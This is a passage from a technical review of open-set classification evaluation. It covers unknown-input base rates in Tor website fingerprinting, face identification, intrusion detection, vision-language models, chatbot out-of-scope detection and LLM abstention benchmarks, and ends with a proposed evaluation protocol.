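Until recently, the unknown visits in these tests came from automated browsers loading popular pages. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, trained an attack on genuine traffic observed at a Tor exit relay, the last relay before the destination. Accuracy was above 95 percent for five monitored sites, but fell below 80 percent for 25 sites and below 60 percent for 100. They concluded that the attack was probably infeasible in practice for more than a small set of sites.

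Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, reached a more alarming conclusion. They object that training at the exit relay handicaps the attacker. The exit reveals only the domain, so all pages of a site become one class even though each has its own traffic pattern. They instead ran a guard, the first relay, where the user's address is visible but the destination is not. They used unlabelled traffic from real users as the unknown visits and generated the known visits with their own automated browsers. In the main test, the training visits to monitored pages came from a computer in Australia and the test visits from one in Canada.

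| Attack | Laboratory data, precision at 10:1 | Real background, precision at 1:1 | Real background, precision at 10:1 | Real background, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.956 | 0.922 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.901 | 0.844 |
| k-fingerprinting | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.307 |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.969 | 0.359 | 0.089 | 0.031 |

The real background barely affected the best attack. Robust Fingerprinting had outperformed that attack on laboratory data but failed here even on an equal mix of known and unknown visits, so the unknown share can't be the main cause of its failure. It relies more on packet timing, which differs between networks. Its precision at 10 to 1 recovered to 0.980 when the training and test sets both contained visits from Australia and Canada.

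Shadbeh and colleagues chose 10 to 1 because it separates good attacks better than an equal mix does, without letting false alarms overwhelm every result. That is a reason to use the ratio in a benchmark, but it isn't evidence that attackers face it. Their own reasoning about the data suggests a much higher ratio for ordinary users. To keep monitored pages out of the background traffic, they chose about 100 pages from sites outside the 10,000 most popular. If the popularity ranking holds for Tor, each page accounts for at most one visit in 10,000, and all of them together for at most about one in 100. (The paper gives one in 10,000 for the whole set, which the ranking alone doesn't guarantee but which may well be true.)

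Based on its two published precisions, Deep Fingerprinting would have an estimated precision of about 0.73 if one visit in 100 were to a monitored page, and about 0.03 if one in 10,000 were. An attacker could raise precision with a stricter threshold but would miss more visits to monitored pages. Choosing rare pages kept the background clean but made 10 to 1 an unrealistic ratio for a user picked at random.

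However, the ratio may be realistic for a particular user. Suppose one user in 1,000 makes a tenth of their visits to monitored pages and nobody else visits those pages. Only one visit in 10,000 across all users is to a monitored page, but for that user the ratio of unmonitored to monitored visits is 9 to 1. If everyone makes 100 visits, the attack raises about nine correct alerts for this user and one false alert for every three other users. Most alerts across the population are false, but an attacker who ignored anyone with fewer than five alerts would rarely accuse the wrong person.

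Wang argues that an attack with low recall can still be dangerous when users visit the same page repeatedly. The argument is weaker if false alarms also repeat. A user who returns every day to an unmonitored page that resembles a monitored one could easily accumulate five alerts.

The unknown share also depends on what counts as an input. Shadbeh and colleagues' guard carried about 1.3 million client circuits (paths through the relays) a day. They discarded spam, incomplete connections and circuits with too little data to be a monitored page, which left about 1 percent. Almost all the circuits from their own monitored visits passed these filters. If one in 100,000 of the original circuits led to a monitored page, the ratio after filtering would be about one in 1,000. A simple filter for obvious unknown inputs can therefore improve precision without changing the classifier.

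### Watch lists, doors and intrusions

Wang names intrusion detection, forensic analysis and medical imaging as other fields where the open world causes difficulty. Unknown inputs are sometimes the overwhelming majority and sometimes very rare, so the errors that matter differ.

The same face identification system can meet almost no unknown people or almost only unknown people. Suppose a camera at a station compares each passing face with 1,000 people on a watch list. If two different people match by mistake once in a million comparisons, and these errors are independent, a stranger has about a 0.1 percent chance of matching someone on the list. Now suppose 100,000 people pass by, ten of them are on the list, and the system recognises nine of those ten. It would also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be right.

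When the same system controls the door of an office with 1,000 enrolled employees, most of the faces it scans are known. If strangers make 1 percent of the attempts, it should let in one stranger per 100,000 attempts on average. Apart from any mix-ups between employees, nearly all the names it gives will be right. Adding people to either list raises the FPR, and at the station it also changes the unknown share if those people pass the camera.

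Intrusion detection is often like the office door example, with normal connections as the known inputs and attacks as the unknown ones. Suppose a network has a million connections a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with a TPR of 0.999 and a URR of 0.99 would reject 99 of the attacks and about 1,000 normal connections, so about 9 percent of its alarms would be real. If half the connections were attacks, 99.9 percent of its alarms would be real. Malware detection has the same base-rate problem when nearly all scanned files are harmless.

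### Estimating the share from rejections

An operator who doesn't know π can try to estimate it from unlabelled traffic. Let R be the fraction of all inputs that the system rejects. These consist of unknown inputs that it rejects correctly and known inputs that it rejects by mistake:

R = π·URR + (1 − π)·(1 − TPR)

Solving for the share gives

π = (R − (1 − TPR)) / (URR − (1 − TPR))

If a system had a TPR of 0.95 and a URR of 0.70 in testing and now rejects 11.5 percent of its inputs, the estimated share of unknown inputs is 0.10. With no unknown inputs, it would reject 5 percent, which is 6.5 percentage points less. An unknown input is 65 percentage points more likely to be rejected than a known one, so the estimate is 6.5 / 65 = 0.10.

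The estimate depends heavily on URR, which the operator measured on surrogate unknowns. If the unknown inputs in use are harder than the surrogates and the true URR is 0.40, the same rejection rate implies a share of 0.19. Without any assumption about URR, the operator can only conclude that the share is at least 0.065/0.95, or about 0.07, because URR can't exceed 1. The share could be as high as 1 if URR were 0.115.

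A small change in the known inputs can also look like a rise in the unknown share. If fog lowers the TPR from 0.95 to 0.94, the system rejects 6 percent of known inputs instead of 5 percent. An operator who still assumed a TPR of 0.95 would estimate an unknown share of 0.015 even if there were no unknown inputs. An error of that size would be minor if the true share were 0.50 but serious if it were 0.001.

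Labelling a random sample avoids these assumptions, if the inputs can be labelled. With 500 labelled inputs and a true unknown share of 0.10, the estimated share would usually be within 2.6 percentage points of the true one. Labelling 250 accepted and 250 rejected inputs, then weighting each group by its size, would reduce this margin to about 2.1 points and also give an estimate of URR in use. Shadbeh and colleagues couldn't label their inputs because their guard doesn't show where a real user is going, and they didn't try to find out, to protect privacy.

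### When unlabelled data can reveal the share

Mixture-proportion estimation is a more general approach that doesn't require a value for URR. It compares a sample of the unlabelled stream with a separate sample of known inputs. For any group of inputs S, such as those with a confidence above 0.99, the stream must contain at least the contribution from known inputs:

P_stream(S) ≥ (1 − π)·P_known(S)

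so

π ≥ 1 − P_stream(S) / P_known(S)

Suppose a classifier assigns confidence above 0.99 to 40 percent of known inputs but to only 36 percent of the stream. The unknown share is then at least 1 − 0.36/0.40, or 0.10. It is exactly 0.10 if no unknown inputs have confidence above 0.99, and 0.114 if 5 percent of them do.

The method can recover π only if some groups of inputs occur among known inputs and essentially never among unknown ones. Narasimhan and colleagues needed a similar assumption when they corrected their wild sample using inputs that no unknown input could resemble. Without it, streams with different unknown shares can have the same distribution, and collecting more unlabelled data won't help distinguish them. For example, if 10 percent of a stream is unknown and 40 percent of those unknown inputs look exactly like known ones, it has the same distribution as a stream where 6 percent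 is unknown and none of it looks known.

The label-finder and the unknown-finder from the comparison of scores both have an AUROC of 0.80, but only the label-finder meets this condition. It gives 60 percent of known inputs higher scores than any unknown input, so the true share can be calculated from this group. The unknown-finder gives 60 percent of unknown inputs lower scores than any known input and scores the rest like known ones. At a true share of 0.10, an estimate from its scores would be 0.06.

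The estimator must also avoid very small groups, because some will have few inputs from the stream by chance, and choosing the lowest ratio would then overestimate π. Changes in the known inputs cause errors too. If fog reduced the fraction of known inputs with confidence above 0.99 from 40 to 30 percent, the method would report an unknown share of 0.25 even if every input was known.

Choi and colleagues avoid estimating the share of unknown inputs during training. They train a classifier to be less confident on an unlabelled pool, such as scans from a new hospital, that contains both known and unknown inputs. Ordinary training on labelled examples counteracts this effect for known inputs but not for unknown ones, so the two kinds become easier to separate. The result relies on the pool containing unknown inputs like those the classifier will later receive. Their assumptions allow the pool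 and the later stream to have different shares, so an estimate of π from the pool may be out of date by the time someone uses it to set a threshold.

### Drift and bursts

An average share can hide long quiet periods and short bursts. Suppose a wildlife camera has a classifier for a few local species, and wind in the grass triggers it repeatedly during one hour of the day. In nine hours, 1 percent of its pictures are unknown, and in the tenth, 91 percent are. If each hour produces the same number of pictures, the average share is 0.10. With a TPR of 0.95, a CCR of 0.90 and a URR of 0.70, the results are:

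| Period | Unknown share π | Open-set accuracy | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each quiet hour | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Windy hour | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| All ten hours | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Open-set accuracy is linear in π, so its average over hours with equal numbers of inputs equals its value at the average share. Bursts therefore don't affect overall accuracy as long as CCR and URR stay fixed, which may not be true of a model that adapts during use. But during the windy hour, more than three quarters of the camera's labels are wrong, compared with 8 percent over the whole period.

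The length of the window limits how well an operator can follow such changes. If the rates are known and constant and the inputs are independent, an operator using the rejection formula can estimate a share of 0.10 to within about one percentage point from 10,000 inputs, but only to within about ten points from 100. A short window would still be enough to detect the windy hour, when the rejection rate jumps from 6 to 64 percent, but not to reliably detect a rise in the share from 0.01 to 0.05. A longer window might hide the windy hour by averaging it with the hours around it. Pictures in a burst also tend to resemble each other, so 100 pictures of the same moving grass provide much less information about URR than 100 independent unknown inputs would.

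## Do large pretrained models remove the problem?

Most of the classifiers described so far learned a fixed set of classes from labelled examples. Large pretrained models learn from vast collections of text and images, and users choose the classes afterwards. These models still classify by choosing from a list, and an input may match nothing on that list even if the model has seen almost every kind of object.

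### A list of names as a closed set

CLIP and other vision-language models turn images and text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the models can compare. Classification takes three steps:

1. The user writes a list of class names, and the model computes an embedding for each.
2. The model computes an embedding for the image.
3. It measures the similarity between the image and each name and returns the most similar name.

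If the list of labels contains only "cat" and "dog", the model gives a photograph of a car one of those labels, although it would probably have labelled the photograph correctly if "car" had been on the list.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, count a class as unknown if its name is missing from the list given to the model, even if the class appeared in the training data. They tested six models on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the photograph's own class removed. Any label assigned in the second run was wrong, and half of the inputs across the two runs were unknown. Many of the unknown inputs were near unknowns, similar to classes still on the list, because removing one dog breed leaves over a hundred others.

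With each model's best-performing confidence score, thresholds that kept 95 percent of the correct labels gave a precision of 46 to 58 percent, not counting known images that the model mislabeled. This implies that the thresholds accepted 53 to 69 percent of the unknown images. If only 1 percent of the images had been unknown, CLIP's precision at the same threshold would have been 99 percent instead of 46.

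### Negative names

Miller and colleagues also added "negative" names to the list. These were random strings such as "braxl", and a model rejected an image if one of them was the closest match. They tried random embeddings as well, which skip the text step. Their counts give these rates:

| Model | Added to the list | CCR | URR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 0.62 | 0 |
| CLIP | 2,500 random words | 0.57 | 0.30 |
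| ImageBind | Nothing | 0.77 | 0 |
| ImageBind | 500 random words | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| ImageBind | 2,500 random words | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| SigLIP | Nothing | 0.76 | 0 |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random words | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random embeddings | 0.21 | 0.95 |

Negative names work like a rejection threshold, and the best number to add depends on π, the share of test inputs that belong to no known class. For ImageBind, open-set accuracy is highest with no negative names when π is below 0.11, with 500 when π is between 0.11 and 0.21, and with 2,500 when π is above 0.21.

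In some models, the negative names helped identify only unknown images that a threshold could have rejected anyway because their confidence was already low. Adding 2,500 words raised CLIP's precision at the 95 percent setting only from 46 to 50 percent.

Adding real class names doesn't solve the problem either. If a new name is wrong for every known image, adding it can turn correct predictions into errors but can't fix existing errors, so closed-set accuracy can only stay the same or fall. When Miller and colleagues added related classes from WordNet to the ImageNet list, performance fell on both known and unknown images. Listing every noun in the dictionary is therefore unlikely to help.

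### Unknown classes when the training data are secret

The classes on the list are the same as those in the training data for a conventional classifier, but they can differ for a pretrained model. Suppose a user leaves "toaster" off the list but includes a phone released after the model's training ended. Toasters are then unknown and the phone is known by Miller and colleagues' definition, while the older definition, based on the training data, reverses these labels.

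Anyone can check the list, whereas many developers don't disclose their training data. But a test based on the list doesn't measure how a model handles something new to it. Researchers can test that by using dates. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a set of questions about current affairs, from October and December 2024. If the correct answer to a question had changed between them, they counted it as one that the models should decline to answer. This method relies on developers giving accurate cut-off dates, and it doesn't work for a model that can search the web.

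Secrecy about training data also makes it hard to tell whether a model has trained on the test questions. Kirichenko and colleagues took some of their test questions from a collection called CoCoNot, and they warn that the Tülu models trained on examples from the same collection. They could find this overlap because Tülu's developers published the training data.

### Requests outside a chatbot's scope

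A banking chatbot has to decide which of its supported actions a customer wants, such as transferring money or checking a balance. This task is called intent classification, and a request that matches no supported action is out of scope. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a widely used test of this task with 150 intents from ten domains.

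| Part | In scope | Out of scope | Unknown share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 15,000 | 100 | 0.007 |
| Validation | 3,000 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Test | 4,500 | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| Total | 22,500 | 1,200 | 0.05 |

Larson and colleagues report accuracy on in-scope requests separately from out-of-scope recall (the URR). They consider accepting an out-of-scope request worse than rejecting a valid one, because a user whose valid request is rejected can try again, while a user whose out-of-scope request is accepted gets a completely wrong response.

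When trained with "out of scope" as a 151st class, BERT, a language model of the time, had an in-scope accuracy of 96.9 percent and an out-of-scope recall of 40.3 percent. With a confidence threshold instead, it had 96.2 and 52.3 percent. If in-scope accuracy counts rejections as errors, the threshold gives the higher open-set accuracy on the test set, 0.88 against 0.87. The extra class would do slightly better if the unknown share were below 0.055. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data with an unknown share of only 0.03, so the threshold may have been too lenient for the test set.

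Later papers changed the proportion of unknown requests in the test set. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moved all 1,200 out-of-scope requests into the test set and used 25, 50 or 75 percent of the intents. If requests for the remaining intents counted as unknown, the unknown share ranged from about 80 percent with the fewest intents to about 41 percent with the most. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) notes that two earlier papers on grouping requests with language models dropped the out-of-scope ones. It keeps them, so a method that can't answer "none" can score at most 82 percent.

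With a large language model, the chatbot's developer can put the intents in the prompt. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) did this with three open models, including Llama 3 70B. The prompt listed the possible intents and defined an out-of-scope label, and the model replied with either an intent or that label. This setup has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who wants fewer false acceptances has to reword the prompt and measure CCR and URR again.

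*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) measured how often models reject a list that contains no correct choice. When the choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models picked "none of the above" 93 to 100 percent of the time. When the choices were plausible wrong answers, the rate was 79 to 88 percent on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and only 7 to 37 percent on ECtHR, a collection of human rights cases. The high rate on random choices is therefore weak evidence that a model would reject a bank customer's out-of-scope requests, which are often close to supported ones.

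### "None of the above" as the right answer

A multiple-choice question is a small classification problem in which the answer options are the classes. If a tester replaces the right option with "none of the above", the question becomes an unknown input, and choosing that option is the correct rejection. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, did this with MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They tested 28 language models and report that accuracy consistently dropped by 30 to 50 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 90.1 to 60.3 percent. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8 to 65.7 percent, a drop slightly smaller than the reported range. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, results were close to normal.

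One explanation is that models choose the least incorrect option, as *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes, much as softmax forces a choice among known classes. This would also explain why performance fell less on mathematics than on business ethics in the tests by Tam and colleagues. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and find that it isn't on the list, whereas an ethics question often requires comparing the options.

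Some questions may also have been unsuitable. If the right answer is "a fetus" and it is removed, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out such questions and checked 200 of its decisions against human judgement. They report 72.4 percent agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance and can't be higher than the uncorrected figure, so at least one figure is wrong. If the 72.4 percent is right, the filter may have left in many ambiguous questions, which would exaggerate the drop.

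Training can improve rejection, but at a cost. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of right and wrong answers, including questions where "none of the above" was correct:

| Role of "none of the above" | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.285 | 0.577 |
| Wrong answer | 0.641 | 0.547 |

If the two kinds of question are equally common, the training raises average accuracy from 0.46 to 0.56. It improves average accuracy only if "none of the above" is the right answer to more than 24 percent of the questions that offer it. At 10 percent, accuracy would fall from 0.61 to 0.55.

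The wording of the option also affects how often a model chooses it. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini correctly chose "None options are correct" 49 percent of the time and "Answer not found" 38 percent of the time. Two testers who word the option differently could therefore measure quite different URRs for the same model on the same questions.

More recent models still give many false answers. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the right answers from questions and let eleven models reply that there was none. In one version of the test, the models answered anyway 12 to 97.5 percent of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate on every benchmark, but it still answered 17 percent of the time on QuALITY, a reading test, 38 percent on GPQA's science questions, and 54 percent on a medical test with images. The Qwen models answered at least 90 percent of the unanswerable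 questions on every benchmark.

Small models can be much worse. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), when "none of the above" was correct, Qwen2.5-7B chose it only 3.2 percent of the time on one set of questions and usually picked a well-known name instead. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that the performance of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also collapsed when the right option was missing, except when the remaining options came from unrelated domains.

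### Questions that a model should not answer

*AbstentionBench* covers a wider range of cases, including questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. Declining includes asking for clarification and pointing out a mistaken assumption.

The share of unanswerable questions varies between datasets. It is one half in the variants of GPQA, GSM8K and MMLU, because Kirichenko and colleagues included each selected question twice, once complete and once without the information needed to answer it. They report accuracy on answerable questions separately from abstention recall, which corresponds to URR. The table combines the two for a given share of unanswerable questions, assuming that unnecessary abstentions count as errors in the reported accuracy. DeepSeek R1 Distill is Llama 3.3 70B with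 extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and s1.1 is Qwen2.5 32B with similar training.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall | Combined, π = 0.10 | Combined, π = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| s1.1 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Both reasoning models outperform their originals when a tenth of the questions are unanswerable but do much worse when half are. The ranking reverses when the unanswerable share reaches 0.13 for the Llama pair and 0.15 for the Qwen pair. Kirichenko and colleagues state that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, which matches the average loss in percentage points (20 for one pair and 28 for the other). In relative terms, the models lost about a third of their correct abstentions.

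The reasoning models' working often included expressions of doubt but ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that such models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to use it. In *AbstentionBench*, a prompt that described when to abstain improved recall. Model size made little difference, as recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores themselves are out of date.

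Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and it missed 17 percent of the abstentions in a sample that people had labelled. Its prompt included the correct decision for each question, which may have influenced its classifications.

Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because abstention precision was close to 1 on most datasets. That precision, like the precision of any rejection method, would be lower if unanswerable questions were rare. A model with a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.95 on an equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions would have a precision of 0.16 if only 1 percent of questions were unanswerable.

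### Scoring rules that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep giving false answers partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper used this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for an answer containing false statements.

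They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would correspond to a target of two thirds.)

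Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 0.3 chance on each of another 40. Its expected results are:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66 | −36 |
| Answer only the 60 | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 36 |

Guessing on the 40 doubtful questions adds 12 right answers and 28 wrong ones. This gains 12 points if wrong answers carry no penalty and loses 72 if each one loses 3 points. The model is the same in both rows, but abstaining on these questions scores higher than guessing once the penalty exceeds 12/28, or about 0.43 points per wrong answer.

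Adding unanswerable questions to a test also changes the incentive to guess if abstaining on them earns a point. As in the general rejection rule, a model then scores best by abstaining when a question is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's answer is to be right. To discourage guessing on hard questions that clearly have answers, the test also needs a penalty for wrong answers or partial credit for abstaining.

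One objection to Kalai and colleagues is that test scores may not be the main reason models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that tests reward guessing but also attributes it to human raters, whose preference for confident answers influences training. In *AbstentionBench*, training Tülu on preferences between answers raised abstention recall from 0.57 to 0.67 in the larger model and from 0.43 to 0.53 in the smaller one. Further training that rewarded verifiably correct answers lowered it by one or two points. These results fit the test-scoring explanation better than the rater-preference one, but the drop was small, and Tülu's training data overlapped with the test.

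A more serious difficulty is that models in the "none of the above" experiments often chose a wrong answer even though "none of the above" earned full credit, so the scoring of those tests can't have made guessing worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues could reply that the models had learned to guess from other tests during training. Even so, a penalty for wrong answers can improve a model's decisions only if it is less confident when it is wrong. A model that is 90 percent confident in the least incorrect option will still answer when the threshold t is 0.75.

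The size of the penalty is also debatable. Kalai and colleagues accept that it should ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer would do, which differs between a trivia game and a medical question. They prefer telling the model a somewhat arbitrary target to hiding the penalty, because a model that adjusts to the stated target could be the best at every setting. They leave open whether existing models adjust in this way. They also acknowledge that dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" treats a small slip and a dangerous falsehood alike, and gives no credit for a useful answer with a warning.

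## What should a fair evaluation report?

Readers can calculate a system's open-set accuracy, selective accuracy and expected cost at any unknown share π if they know its CCR, TPR and URR at a fixed threshold. Many papers don't report these rates. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the usual measures for images are AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, and FPR at 95 percent TPR. None of them depends on whether the classifier predicts the right class.

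Even the FPR can be ambiguous. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found that two published figures for FPR at 95 percent TPR were different measures, because the papers used different classes as the positive class. If unknown inputs are the positive class, the figure is the share of known inputs that a system rejects when it rejects 95 percent of unknown ones.

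The choice of which inputs count as positive can reverse a ranking by FPR. The label-finder and the unknown-finder from the comparison of scores both have an AUROC of 0.80. With known inputs as positive, the label-finder's FPR is 0.875 and the unknown-finder's is 0.38. With unknown inputs as positive, the two figures swap.

Some fields have no common evaluation standard. *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of systems that recognise human actions in video, describes its field's open-set protocols and measures as scattered. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) finds no standard terminology or protocol for identifying faces when some people are not enrolled. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) sets a better example by defining each measure with a formula and reporting average precision separately for each share of unknown inputs.

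### A protocol in seven steps

A fair evaluation would go like this:

1. Name the known classes and describe each kind of unknown input, including how closely it resembles them.
2. Use different unknown classes for training, for setting the threshold and for the test.
3. Fix the threshold before testing.
4. Report CCR, TPR, and the URR for each kind of unknown input, with the number of inputs behind each rate.
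5. State π for the test set and the reason for choosing it.
6. Plot open-set accuracy and selective accuracy over a range of π, beside the scores for accepting everything and rejecting everything.
7. State the cost of each kind of error.

### Keeping the unknown inputs apart

BC, Chaudhary and Nepal (*Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification*, 2026) tested systems that identify cattle from photographs of their muzzles and reject animals that are not enrolled. In an early version of the test, with a threshold meant to accept one unknown photograph in 1,000, CCR was only 23.8 percent, give or take 20.9 points. They attributed this to three mistakes in the test. Some "unknown" animals had appeared in the training data, they had chosen the version of the network using the same photographs as in the final test, and some animals were in the database under two names. After they corrected these mistakes,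 CCR was 93.6 percent.

The mistakes here made the system look worse, although overlap between training and test data usually makes a system look better. When an animal has two names, one may be enrolled while the other counts as unknown. The "unknown" photographs then match an enrolled animal almost perfectly, and a threshold high enough to reject them also rejects most genuine matches.

In the corrected test, BC and colleagues divided 249 animals into 124 known ones, 50 unknown ones for choosing the network version and the threshold, and 75 other unknown ones for the final test. Dividing the photographs instead would not have been enough, because the same animal could have appeared in two groups.

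Unknown inputs can influence a system that never trains on them, for example through the choice of when to stop training. In the dog protocol of *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, the entropic open-set loss (EOS) led ordinary softmax training by 12 points in correct classification rate (CCR) at a false positive rate of 0.1, after 120 rounds of training. The paper also reports results from stopping at the round with the best validation score, which was calculated partly from images of the negative classes used in EOS training. CCR then rose to 0.664 for softmax and 0.683 for EOS, so EOS's lead shrank to 2 points.

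The paper advises against stopping softmax training early because closed-set accuracy falls, although it fell by only about one point in this test. If researchers stopped only the EOS network early, EOS would appear to lead by 13 points. An evaluation should therefore list every choice that involved unknown inputs, including when to stop training.

### Fixing the threshold

A small change in the threshold can greatly change the result. *ProtoConNet* (2025), which describes a method for learning image classes from a few examples, tried four thresholds between 0.0021 and 0.0024. Over that range, accuracy on unknown inputs fell from 86.0 to 74.7 percent, while accuracy on known inputs hardly changed. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing these results could report the higher figure without improving the method.

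BC and colleagues also tested thresholds set in advance. They set each model's threshold to accept 1 percent of the photographs of 50 unknown animals, then tested it on the other 75. Their own network accepted 1.03 percent of the photographs of those 75 animals. MegaDescriptor-L, a larger model for recognising individual animals, accepted 2.44 percent, although it had the better CCR when the test data determined the threshold. They conclude that a model with better scores doesn't necessarily have a more transferable threshold. The 50 animals had about 930 photographs, so about nine photographs determined each threshold, and a few unusual animals could explain part of the difference.

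The evaluation should also state the rule for choosing the threshold. Pilarek and colleagues write that they chose the threshold that maximised either the open-set classification rate or AUROC. But AUROC calculated from the scores is the same at every threshold, so it cannot be used to choose one. If they calculated it from the accept-or-reject decisions, it would equal balanced accuracy, and the chosen threshold would suit a stream with equal numbers of known and unknown inputs.

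### Counts and sampling error

The number of test inputs determines how precisely a rate is known. For a rate r measured on n independent inputs, the approximate 95 percent interval is

r ± 1.96·√(r(1 − r)/n)

A URR of 0.70 measured on 100 unknown inputs has an interval of ±9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.79. With 5,000 inputs, the interval is ±1.3 points. The formula is unreliable near 0 and 1. If a system rejected all 100 unknown inputs, the formula would give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which works better at the extremes, would run from 0.96 to 1.

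Two systems can be compared more precisely if they are tested on the same inputs. Suppose their URRs on 1,000 unknown inputs are 0.70 and 0.73, and they disagree on only 50 of those inputs. The better system rejects 40 of the 50, and the other rejects the remaining 10. The interval for the three-point difference is then ±1.4 points, compared with ±4 if each system had been tested on a different set of 1,000.

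The width of the interval also depends on the number of unknown classes. Suppose 5,000 unknown images come from 50 classes with 100 images each, and the correlation between a system's decisions on two images of the same class is 0.1. The variance of the URR is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as large as it would be for independent images. The 5,000 images provide about as much information as 460 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±1.3 to ±4.2 points. BC and colleagues allowed for this correlation by resampling whole animals instead of photographs. They repeated the calculation on 2,000 resamples and used the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

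Repeating a test with the same unknown inputs doesn't measure how much the results depend on the choice of those inputs. Cruz and colleagues reported standard deviations below 0.005 across their five sets of known images. They apparently used the same unknown images in all five tests, so the deviations don't include the sampling error in URR.

An average correct classification rate (CCR) can hide differences between known classes. A threshold that rejects 10 percent of all known inputs might reject almost none from one class and half from another. *GHOST* measures how much CCR varies across classes when all of them share one threshold, and notes that few researchers had measured such variation even for closed-set accuracy.

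### Re-weighting separate samples

The test set doesn't need to have the same unknown share as the deployed system. A tester can measure CCR on a large sample of known inputs and each URR on a large sample of that kind of unknown input. Anyone can then combine the rates for any share and any mix of kinds:

OSA = (1 − π)·CCR + π·Σₖ wₖ·URRₖ

Here wₖ is the expected fraction of unknown inputs that belong to kind k.

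Suppose a system has a CCR of 0.90 and a URR of 0.70, and 1 percent of its inputs in use will be unknown. Two test sets of 10,000 inputs would give these intervals, in percentage points:

| Test set | URR | OSA at π = 0.01 | OSA at π = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 known, 100 unknown | ±9.0 | ±0.6 | ±4.5 |
| 5,000 known, 5,000 unknown | ±1.3 | ±0.8 | ±0.8 |

The test set that matches the deployed share of unknown inputs estimates open-set accuracy at that share slightly better than the balanced set does, because nearly all deployed inputs belong to known classes. But it gives a poor estimate of URR, and its estimate of open-set accuracy becomes unreliable if the share of unknown inputs rises. The balanced set gives much better estimates at other shares.

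Re-weighting assumes that the rates don't change with the stream, which is not true of classifiers that adapt during use. It also applies only at the tested threshold. Operators may want a different one, so researchers should publish either the rates at several thresholds or the confidence score for every test input.

### A complete report for a recycling sorter

Suppose a recycling plant is considering a camera that sorts items into 12 kinds of packaging. The near unknowns are other kinds of packaging, and the far unknowns are things like shoes and cables. The developers trained the classifier on known items only. They then set the threshold to accept 90 percent of a separate sample of known items, so they needed no surrogate unknowns. The test gave these counts:

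| | Accepted, right label | Accepted, wrong label | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known items | 4,300 | 200 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Near unknowns | 0 | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Far unknowns | 0 | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

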